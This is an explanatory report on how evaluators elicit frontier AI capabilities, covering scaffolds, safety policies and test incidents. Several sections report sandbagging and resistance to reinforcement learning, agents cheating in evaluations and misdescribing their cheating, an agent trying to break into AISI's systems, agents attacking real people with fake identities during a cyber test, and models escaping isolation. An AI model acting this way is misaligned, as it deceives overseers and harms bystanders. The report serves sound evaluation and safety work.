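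Redwood Research explains why training on correct answers might bring out abilities a model is hiding. If a simple line of reasoning such as "this is a test, so I should do badly" causes the poor score, training can easily improve the score by removing that reasoning. The experiments in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) partly support this. Researchers prepared ten models, some of which hid their abilities, and a separate team tried to tell which were which. Training did bring out hidden abilities, but ten models and one team were too few to show how reliably anyone could detect sandbagging.

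The researchers warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier studies, arguing that breaking a trivial lock reveals little about the method used. *Exploration Hacking* gives a concrete reason to worry. Its researchers trained models to avoid the actions that would earn a high reward on biosecurity or AI research tasks. Because reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions a model tries, these models resisted it, and they maintained their performance on unrelated tasks.

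In principle, an evaluator can respond by telling the model which approach to try or by supplying good solutions written by people, as long as people know what a good solution looks like. Redwood Research also suggests looking for suspicious patterns, such as a model that falls below the trend of its predecessors or fails easy tasks while solving hard ones. The Redwood author did not think that models at the time could sandbag in a well-targeted way. That judgement predates current models, so evaluators would have to check whether it still holds for each new one.

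### Scaffolds that nobody has invented yet

All of these methods test a model using only techniques that exist at the time. In 2023, this limitation led to a short exchange under *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger defended responsible scaling policies, under which a company stops building or releasing more capable models if tests show dangerous capabilities that it isn't ready to handle. He claimed that with fine-tuning and careful engineering, evaluators could test capabilities "reliably and robustly".

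David Krueger strongly disagreed. He wrote that new ways of getting more out of models arrive often and without warning, and gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example. A system with tools can also do far more than the language model inside it. Evaluators may have privileged access to the model, but they are competing with "the entire world's ingenuity". The strictest version of the requirement came from a commenter on another copy of the post, who wrote that for misuse, the testers' methods would have to be as good as "anything people will come up with later".

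Hubinger replied within hours that his statement had probably been too strong, but that the problem was "not that bad". He argued that scaffolds had not usually improved results by much compared with using larger models. Evaluators could also test directly for the abilities that would make future scaffolds powerful, such as whether a model can correct its own mistakes. The problem mainly affected widely released models. A company could keep its most capable model in-house, or give it only to partners whose scaffolds it could test in advance.

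The evidence since then is mixed on the first point. METR's study a few months later and its comparison with Claude Code and Codex fit what Hubinger said, but the results from Naptime and ARC-AGI-3 do not. Even if scaffolding gains are small relative to gains from larger models, as he remarked, a small gain could be enough to make a model dangerous if it is already close to that level.

His second suggestion is more useful, because the ability to notice and correct errors would help a model in almost any scaffold. Evaluators can also measure that ability before the better scaffold exists. But measuring it would not have predicted gains from supplying something the model lacked, such as a debugger or a memory that keeps its reasoning.

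Restricting access is the most dependable of the three replies, but also the hardest to reconcile with how companies now sell models. It works because the developer can still respond. Redwood Research builds a general approach on this, in which evaluators treat the model's use over the next few months as fixed, test it under slightly pessimistic assumptions, and repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. They then need a margin only for what people might invent before the next test, and they can study published scaffolds such as OpenClaw instead of trying to anticipate them.

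Forecasting can help set the interval between tests. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* proposes predicting the gains from future scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning as compute-equivalent gains, the measure that Davidson and colleagues introduced. Suppose a model would need ten times its training computation to reach a dangerous level, and new scaffolds provide the equivalent of a threefold increase each year. The total gain would be threefold after one year and ninefold after two, just short of the dangerous level. A yearly test would catch this in time if the forecast were right. The paper acknowledges that its proposal involves a good deal of guesswork, so a cautious developer would test more often than such a calculation suggests.

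Once a model's weights are public, retesting can warn defenders, but the developer can't recall the model. The safety margin for an open release therefore has to cover every scaffold that people will build around the model for as long as anyone uses it, and no evaluator knows how to estimate that. A developer can still release a model openly when its score is far below any dangerous level, or when a comparable open model already exists. When the score is close to a dangerous level, the developer has much less reason to rely on an evaluator's failure to elicit a dangerous capability than it would if it could withdraw the model later.

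## Whose scaffold should the test copy?

An evaluator can test a model in the scaffold from the developer's own product, in one simple scaffold used for every model, in whatever scaffold a realistic attacker could build, or in the best scaffold anyone could build. The same model may score differently in each, so a developer that promises to hold back any model above a certain score has to say which scaffold the score comes from.

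### What each choice is good for

The best reason to test a model in the developer's own scaffold is that most people will run it there. Even most of the hackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts had used Claude Code. Testing in the product also measures the effect of its permission rules and filters, and the developer has probably trained the model to work there. Such a test suits questions about ordinary use, such as how often an agent deletes files it should have kept, but it is a poor guide to determined misuse because attackers such as GTG-1002 add their own scaffolding.

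Expected use also includes work inside the developer's company, which begins before any customer sees the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. A test in the customer product would not show whether that isolation holds. OpenAI had reason to check, because its models compromised systems at Hugging Face in July.

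Using one simple scaffold for every model makes scores comparable. AISI does this, with a low token limit, when it measures time horizons on hacking tasks. It acknowledges that the set-up "artificially lowers success rates and understates what models can do". But if its engineers had improved the scaffold for each new model, nobody could tell how much of the trend came from the models and how much from the engineers' work.

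AISI tracks this trend to help governments prepare, and a consistent underestimate works well for that. It would be a bad basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, because underestimating the model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. AISI allows far more tokens on its cyber ranges because it wants to know what a model can complete there. In May 2026 it reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

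It makes sense to copy a realistic attacker when the question is who could cause harm with the model. A scaffold that a criminal could assemble in a week then matters even if no customer ever uses it, and one that no plausible attacker could build does not. Choosing which attacker to copy is difficult because a single activist with stolen keys and a state-backed group with months to work would build very different systems around the same model. An evaluator who copies the activist learns little about what the group could do.

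Anthropic has tried to measure what attackers can do instead of guessing, although it was testing safeguards rather than scaffolds. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an in-house method that found at least as many jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties on its biological-weapons filters that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. In October it declared the goal complete. Anthropic judged its own result, but an evaluator could test a scaffold the same way, by checking whether outsiders can do better.

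The test should copy the best scaffold anyone could build when a mistake would be irreversible, as with the release of a model's weights. If the model can't do the dangerous task even with that scaffold, the evaluator doesn't have to guess who the attackers will be. In practice, this means using the best known scaffold and adding a safety margin.

### Where the choices conflict

An evaluator can avoid some of the conflict by running several tests with different scaffolds. Adding a second ready-made scaffold is cheap when an attempt costs about $10, the average in AISI's hacking tests. But building a new one for a particular model takes skilled people weeks, and they may be the scarcest resource before a release.

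More testing cannot make one score serve every purpose. The scaffold can stay the same for every model or change to suit each one, but it can't do both. Evaluators also have to switch safeguards on to measure the product and off to find out what the model can do. The conflict becomes serious when the scores point to different decisions. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and its evaluators get these results:

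| Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The product, with safeguards on | 12% |
| The simple scaffold that every model gets | 31% |
| One built to match a criminal group with ten engineers | 46% |
| The best one that outside specialists could build | 58% |

All four scores can be correct, but only the last would stop the release. A developer that chooses the scaffold after seeing the results could release the model and cite the other three in its favour. It should therefore choose the scaffold when it sets the threshold.

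The right choice depends on whether the developer can reverse the release later. If the model is behind an API and will be tested again in three months, the developer can reasonably base its decision on the 46% score plus a margin. A margin of five points would be enough to stop the release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should use the 58% score, because somebody will probably publish a scaffold as good as the specialists' while people are still using the model.

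### What the EU's Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (10 July 2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires companies to consider both attackers and expected use. According to the Commission, independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

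Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the Code to use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Examples include adjusting test-time compute, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning the model. Signatories must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", which means copying a realistic attacker. They must also "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools.

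The expected context includes the developer's product and also systems that the developer knows people have built around similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. If a developer knows that people run its current model in OpenClaw, it would therefore struggle to justify testing the next model only in its own product. Under the Code's glossary, the context also includes the developer's own use of a model, so agents that work inside the company matter too.

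Both duties are minimums. The techniques must be "at least state-of-the-art", and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. It also describes the purpose of elicitation as measuring what "can likely be attained". The most natural reading is that evaluators must use the best known methods, with as much effort as the attackers and users they can foresee would put in, rather than build the best scaffold anyone can.

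The developer has a lot of freedom in choosing those attackers because it writes the risk scenario. If the scenario features a lone criminal, the test can be much weaker than if it features a well-funded group. In its rules on the theft of model weights, the Code describes a group about as capable as ten experienced security professionals, with several months, a budget of up to EUR 1 million and existing infrastructure for attacks. Appendix 3.2 does not apply these numbers to evaluations, but a developer could adopt them for its hacking tests.

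Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, roughly the month METR hoped its own procedure would take. The evaluation team should also have enough computation for long runs and reruns, enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Comparability matters when a developer wants an exemption. Under the Code, a developer need not commission independent outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. But two models may tie in one scaffold and differ in another, as XBOW reported of GPT-5 and o3. The Code requires a safety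 margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. A developer that relies on this exemption would be wise to compare the models in at least one strong scaffold as well.

### What the companies promise

The companies' own policies are looser than the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

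Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, says that the company's evaluators "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". They do this to assess the "systems that will likely be produced with the model", given the threats the company has identified. This comes close to the realistic-attacker standard, but the framework does not explain how evaluators should decide what scaffolding is appropriate. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement overall but criticises its continued reliance on the company's internal judgement.

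Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it does, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it also uses its own progress as evidence because it does not expect any other group to work harder at automating that research. This is reasonable, since the scaffolds its researchers use every day are the ones it expects to be used and are probably close to the best available. The argument would not work for hacking, where a specialist company or a state agency may well try harder than an AI developer.

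Under the framework, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment mainly when the model changes materially. A much better public scaffold around an unchanged model would not meet that condition. For that case, Google DeepMind relies on a safety buffer and monitoring after release, and it may test more often if progress makes the buffer too small.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. According to an outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. The review also notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

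OpenAI's most serious risk level for hacking, Critical, already assumes some scaffolding, so it describes an agent rather than a bare model. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached this level, it said that "with the right tools and access" the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

OpenAI is changing these rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.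 Safety cases could improve elicitation, because a developer who relies on a low score in one has to explain why the testers' effort was sufficient.

Anthropic's policy has moved in the other direction, from numbers to a general promise. The first version, from September 2023, mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced these figures with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer.

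The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, mentions the requirement to match adversaries only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to explain its reasoning in more detail than a score would allow.

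The policy's thresholds still include some of the lost detail. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, the concern is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. An evaluator could use these descriptions to work out what scaffolding each group might build, but the policy no longer requires evaluators to do so.

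Federal guidance in the United States also starts from the attacker, but it is voluntary. In draft guidelines on misuse risk, revised in January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises developers to profile the people who might misuse a model and to measure the risk with those people in mind.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't check whether a developer has kept to its standard. Under the Code, signatories publish only summaries, with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office can ask for a detailed description of each evaluation and of how the model fits into larger systems, so it may know which scaffold produced a result when customers and independent researchers do not.

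In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight developers' disclosures with Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in hacking tests and "pass@5" scores in some biology tests. A pass@5 score is the share of tasks a model completes at least once in five attempts. These scores are useful, but developers should also report single-attempt scores, because someone who can't check the answers gains little from an occasional success.

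In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but reports that none reaches the High level in AI self-improvement. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, it applies the safeguards for that level even if its tests understated the model's ability. But weak elicitation could have produced the self-improvement finding. Readers therefore most need to know the scaffold, tools and budget behind results that place a model below the High level.

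The announcements about Astra leave similar questions open. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, cited the company's latest internal evaluations and expert assessments as the reasons it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's September description of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access" doesn't specify the tools, the number of attempts or the amount of computation. A company that wants to know whether an ordinary criminal could do the same with Astra needs those details. AISI's results for Zero Energy are more useful because they give the time and cost of a successful run, the models' starting position and the protections that were missing.

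Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its argument about misaligned models on the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well these capabilities were elicited.

Anthropic's own history shows that a stated standard does not guarantee good tests. When it revised its policy in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". (Best-of-N means making several attempts and keeping the best one.) Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation, and it extended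 the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing. The longer interval gives evaluators time to build better scaffolds, but everyone else also has longer to improve theirs before the next round.

A developer could disclose most of what readers need in one paragraph. The developer would describe the scaffold and its tools, give the token limit and number of attempts, and state whether the tested model still refused harmful requests. The developer would also report how many weeks people spent on elicitation and how much their last changes raised the score. McFadyen and colleagues found that many publications omit even the token limit.

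### Does worst-case testing exaggerate the risk?

Few attackers have the skill or money to build the best possible scaffold. One can therefore object that testing with such a scaffold overstates what a typical attacker can do, and that a developer may hold back a useful model because of an attack nobody will carry out. The usual reply is that costs fall and people share scaffolds, so many people may be able to do next year what only experts can do now.

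An example with costs shows how far each argument holds. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Suppose an attacker faces a harder network, where a run costs the same but a simple scaffold succeeds 5% of the time. A specialist scaffold would raise the success rate to 40%, but building it would take two engineers six months and cost $200,000. If somebody published that scaffold, another attacker could adapt it in a week for $4,000. The attacker can recognise a success and retry after a failure, so the average running cost per success is $168 divided by the success rate.

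| Scaffold | Cost before the first run | Running cost per success | Total for 1 success | Total for 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $0 | $3,360 | $3,360 | $336,000 |
| Specialist, built from scratch | $200,000 | $420 | $200,420 | $242,000 |
| Specialist, downloaded and adapted | $4,000 | $420 | $4,420 | $46,000 |

The objection is right about an attacker with one target. A $200,000 scaffold would save about $2,900 in running costs per success, so it would take 69 successes to recover the money. A patient attacker would instead run the simple scaffold about twenty times. To estimate the risk from such attackers, an evaluator should test the simple scaffold with many attempts.

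Cheaper computation makes attacks more affordable but weakens the incentive to build elaborate scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold in about a year. After such a fall, a success with the simple scaffold would cost $336. The specialist scaffold would save about $294 per success, so an attacker would need about 680 successes to justify building it. Sharing makes elaborate scaffolds more worthwhile, since at the original prices a downloaded scaffold repays the week of work from the second success onwards.

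The calculation changes if failed attempts can alert the defenders. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught before it succeeds. An attacker who keeps trying then succeeds before being caught a third of the time (5 ÷ 15) with the simple scaffold and 80% of the time (40 ÷ 50) with the specialist one. A group that badly wants access to a particular network would have good reason to pay for the specialist scaffold. The group described in the EU's rules on theft, with up to EUR 1 million to spend, could afford it.

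The objection is weakest when the simple scaffold never succeeds. No amount of retrying would help then, and a specialist scaffold that succeeded even occasionally would give attackers a new ability. One skilled team that published such a scaffold could pass that ability on to people who could never have built it themselves, although those people would still have to get past the developer's safeguards or use an open model. Evaluators with limited time should therefore try their strongest scaffolds first on the dangerous tasks that a model has never completed with a simple one.

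## Can testing at full strength mislead or do harm?

Under-elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, but heavy elicitation can make it look stronger. A developer may then hold back a harmless model, or outsiders may stop trusting the tests. An overestimate also undermines the one inference that evaluators usually consider safe, which is that a model has an ability if it completes a task requiring it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* says that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the ability, but this holds only if the agent did the work the task's designers intended.

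### Memorised answers, fitted scaffolds and hints

Many hacking exercises come from public contests, and contestants often publish their solutions. A model that saw one of these solutions in training may repeat it instead of working out the attack. If the scaffold includes a web browser, the agent can also look up the solution during the test.

Evaluators can check for memorised answers by writing private tasks, comparing scores on tasks published before and after the model's training data ends, or slightly changing an old task. If they move a security flaw to another part of the program and the score collapses, the model had probably memorised the answer. Memorisation can also be dangerous, because attackers often use flaws that are already public, and a model that remembers how to exploit one can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

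A team can fit a scaffold to a test without writing any answers into it. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a scaffold on 50 tasks, and every version gives the agent a 40% chance of solving each task. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven points, and the best of the 20 will average about 53%. A team that honestly reports this score still overstates the agent's ability by about 13 points, and the winning version should score only about 40% on new tasks. METR's elicitation procedure includes a separate test set for this reason, but the protection fails if the team then chooses between scaffolds by their test-set scores.

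Human hints usually enter through the scaffold's instructions. An engineer who has read the failed runs may add a line about where to look, which gives the agent knowledge it did not find by itself. Whether this is an error depends on what the attacker in the threat model would know. General advice, such as checking each result before moving on, is fair because anyone could include it, but a hint about one particular target is fair only if the attacker could have inside information. The evaluator can measure a hint's effect by removing it and repeating the task.

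Sometimes the test environment accidentally makes the task easier, as Zero Energy's misconfigured router did. AISI disclosed the fault with the results, so readers can at least allow for it until a corrected version is ready.

### Cheating

Agents also find shortcuts that nobody gave them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's hacking tasks, an agent has to find a hidden string, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI had a language model read the full record of each run and flag any attempt to go beyond those limits. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat, but all five models tried to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

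The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the way developers train a model matters more.

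These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. AISI's staff also read transcripts before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheat that escaped them. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. Suppose an agent honestly solves 30% of its tasks and passes another 12% by cheating. The evaluators will report a score of 33% if they catch three-quarters of the cheats and count them as failures, and 42% if they catch none.

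Asking the model is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and sometimes claimed that the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

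One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a mistake in its set-up. An agent kept working on it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, though AISI believes it could have worked against less secure systems. An evaluator should give such a run no credit for the task but should still report it, because the attack is evidence of the agent's hacking ability and of what it will do unasked.

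Cheating made one of METR's measurements unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts runs with cheating.

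| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose an agent attempts a 40-hour task ten times. It cheats in four runs, and of the other six it succeeds in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten runs could put its 50% time horizon below, at or above 40 hours.

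Counting cheats as failures underestimates a model that could have done the work but found a shortcut first. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it skipped, and discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's usual rule. METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible fallback, but a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it.

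When there is time, the evaluator should close the loophole, state the rule clearly and run the task again. The scaffold's instructions may also need to change. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Telling an agent never to give up is an ordinary way to improve elicitation, so it may raise the score partly because the agent takes more shortcuts.

### When the scaffold changes the question

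A scaffold can also change what a test measures. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The study collected 62,808 evaluations and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference, each lowering the average safety score by 0.8 points. One was a ReAct loop, and the other had a second call to the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. In this scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the answers in a final call.

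Three of the four benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and the splitting step in map-reduce usually dropped the answer options. The separate calls therefore answered an open-ended question, and the final call had to turn their text back into one of the original options. The results may not mean that map-reduce makes models less safe.

Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options to find out how much the format mattered. Without the options, scores rose by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 on the sycophancy test, but fell by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. Scaffolding had little effect when the format stayed the same. On open-ended questions, the models gave 843 acceptable answers out of 1,100 when asked directly and 837 in a scaffold that included the full question in every call.

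Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore seems to come from the answer format, although the share is uncertain. Removing the options raised scores on the bias and sycophancy tests, so their removal alone cannot explain why map-reduce lowered the average. The loss probably occurs when the final call converts free text into a choice. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, which may also account for some of the difference between the formats. Averaging also hides opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

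None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but a test that does could have the same fault. If a scaffold splits a chemistry problem and drops one of its conditions, the lower score may reflect the missing condition rather than the model's knowledge. Evaluators can catch such errors by reading what the model received in each call and comparing its answers with their grades. Gringras compared answers with grades and found that a 48-point gap in one set of scores came from a bug in the scoring code.

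### Agents that acted outside the test

A realistic test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access to match what a capable human attacker has. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In ten of the runs, agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

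In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so none of them broke out of the test environment. It had accepted the risk of such access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents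 with the right instructions sometimes acted the same way.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of an incident like this as well as the chance of a success. If each run has a 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of ten runs goes wrong is about 90%. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but some of AISI's agents reused accounts that others had left behind. The 9-in-43 rate also comes from a single hard and partly misconfigured exercise, so applying it to hacking tests in general would be a mistake.

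AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognise where the exercise ends. AISI (2026) writes in its own account of the investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

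In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, also in July, the models escaped an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the intrusion. The Decoder connects the attack with the cheating that AISI measured, because the models seem to have been trying to improve their performance on a benchmark.

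SC Media also describes a more mundane failure in a test environment run by Irregular. The model had been told that the environment could not reach the internet, but it could, and the name of a fictional target matched a real website. An OpenAI model mistook the real site for the target and attacked it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed. Irregular later attributed the incidents its customers disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario.

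These failures call for different precautions. AISI needed to decide whether its agents required open internet access, and Irregular needed to check that its test environment was offline. OpenAI needed isolation strong enough to contain models it was testing for hacking ability.

### What offline testing loses

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations. Its hacking tests no longer include open internet access by default, and anyone who wants it has to justify it. AISI also decided to audit old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in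 UK cyber test* reports that these transcripts contain close to four million messages.

According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, OpenAI's most capable models now train with a large stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. Physically separating the data centres from the internet would cost much more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has pointed out that research teams would then have to work at the data centres.

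An offline hacking test is less realistic. Its stored web pages will not include a software flaw disclosed that morning. The agent can't open an account with an outside company, rent a server or download a tool the evaluators did not think to supply. It also can't deceive a real person, which is a common way to break into a network. An agent that would use any of these options may therefore perform worse in the test than it would for an attacker, which is the under-elicitation that evaluators use scaffolds to avoid.

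Evaluators can restore some of the realism with local copies of common tools, imitation websites and simulated people. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 had attempted the same type of attack in July, but the simulated attacks put nobody outside AISI at risk. Offline tests also make it easier to prevent models from cheating with published solutions, because evaluators can remove these from the stored pages.

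However, an agent may more easily recognise an artificial environment as a test. In April, AISI ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was. A model that recognises a test could behave differently.

Evaluators could estimate how much offline testing lowers a model's scores by running harmless tasks with and without live internet access. They could then add the difference to their safety margin. The difference might not be the same on dangerous tasks, but it would give them some evidence of how large the margin should be.

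### Can evaluators' own scaffolds do damage?

A scaffold that gets a model to its best performance in a test will usually work outside the test too. If an evaluator spends months building one that completes attacks no public scaffold can, and then publishes the code, an attacker can use it without doing that work.

Evaluators share their tools. AISI published its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024 and released parts of its research software in June 2026. Most such sharing probably adds little danger, because anyone can already download a competent loop with tools or even a complete attack framework. Sharing is most worrying when a specialist scaffold makes a dangerous task possible for the first time.

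An evaluator can keep such a scaffold private. It can give the full results to the developer and the government, and publish only the score, the token budget and a general description. It can release the code later, once public scaffolds get similar results from the same model. But secrecy makes the score harder to check and keeps the scaffold from people who would use it to defend networks. Giving a second evaluator and vetted defenders access would reduce both problems.

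Keeping the code private may only delay attackers. They can learn from a high score that a better scaffold is possible, and a coding agent might be able to build one from a detailed description. In October, AISI published a related study of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited information, because this affects how well access controls work. An evaluator worried about a particular scaffold should therefore be careful with the description as well as the code.

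Keeping the results private also doesn't stop the developer from using the scaffold. If a scaffold brings out a model's best performance in AI research, the developer can immediately use it to do AI research. When a developer tests its own model, this probably adds little to what it would do anyway, because AI companies already have strong reasons to build such scaffolds. Testing may add more when an outside evaluator finds a better design and hands it over. The evaluator could instead give the developer the scores and enough evidence to check them, but keep the scaffold's code private.
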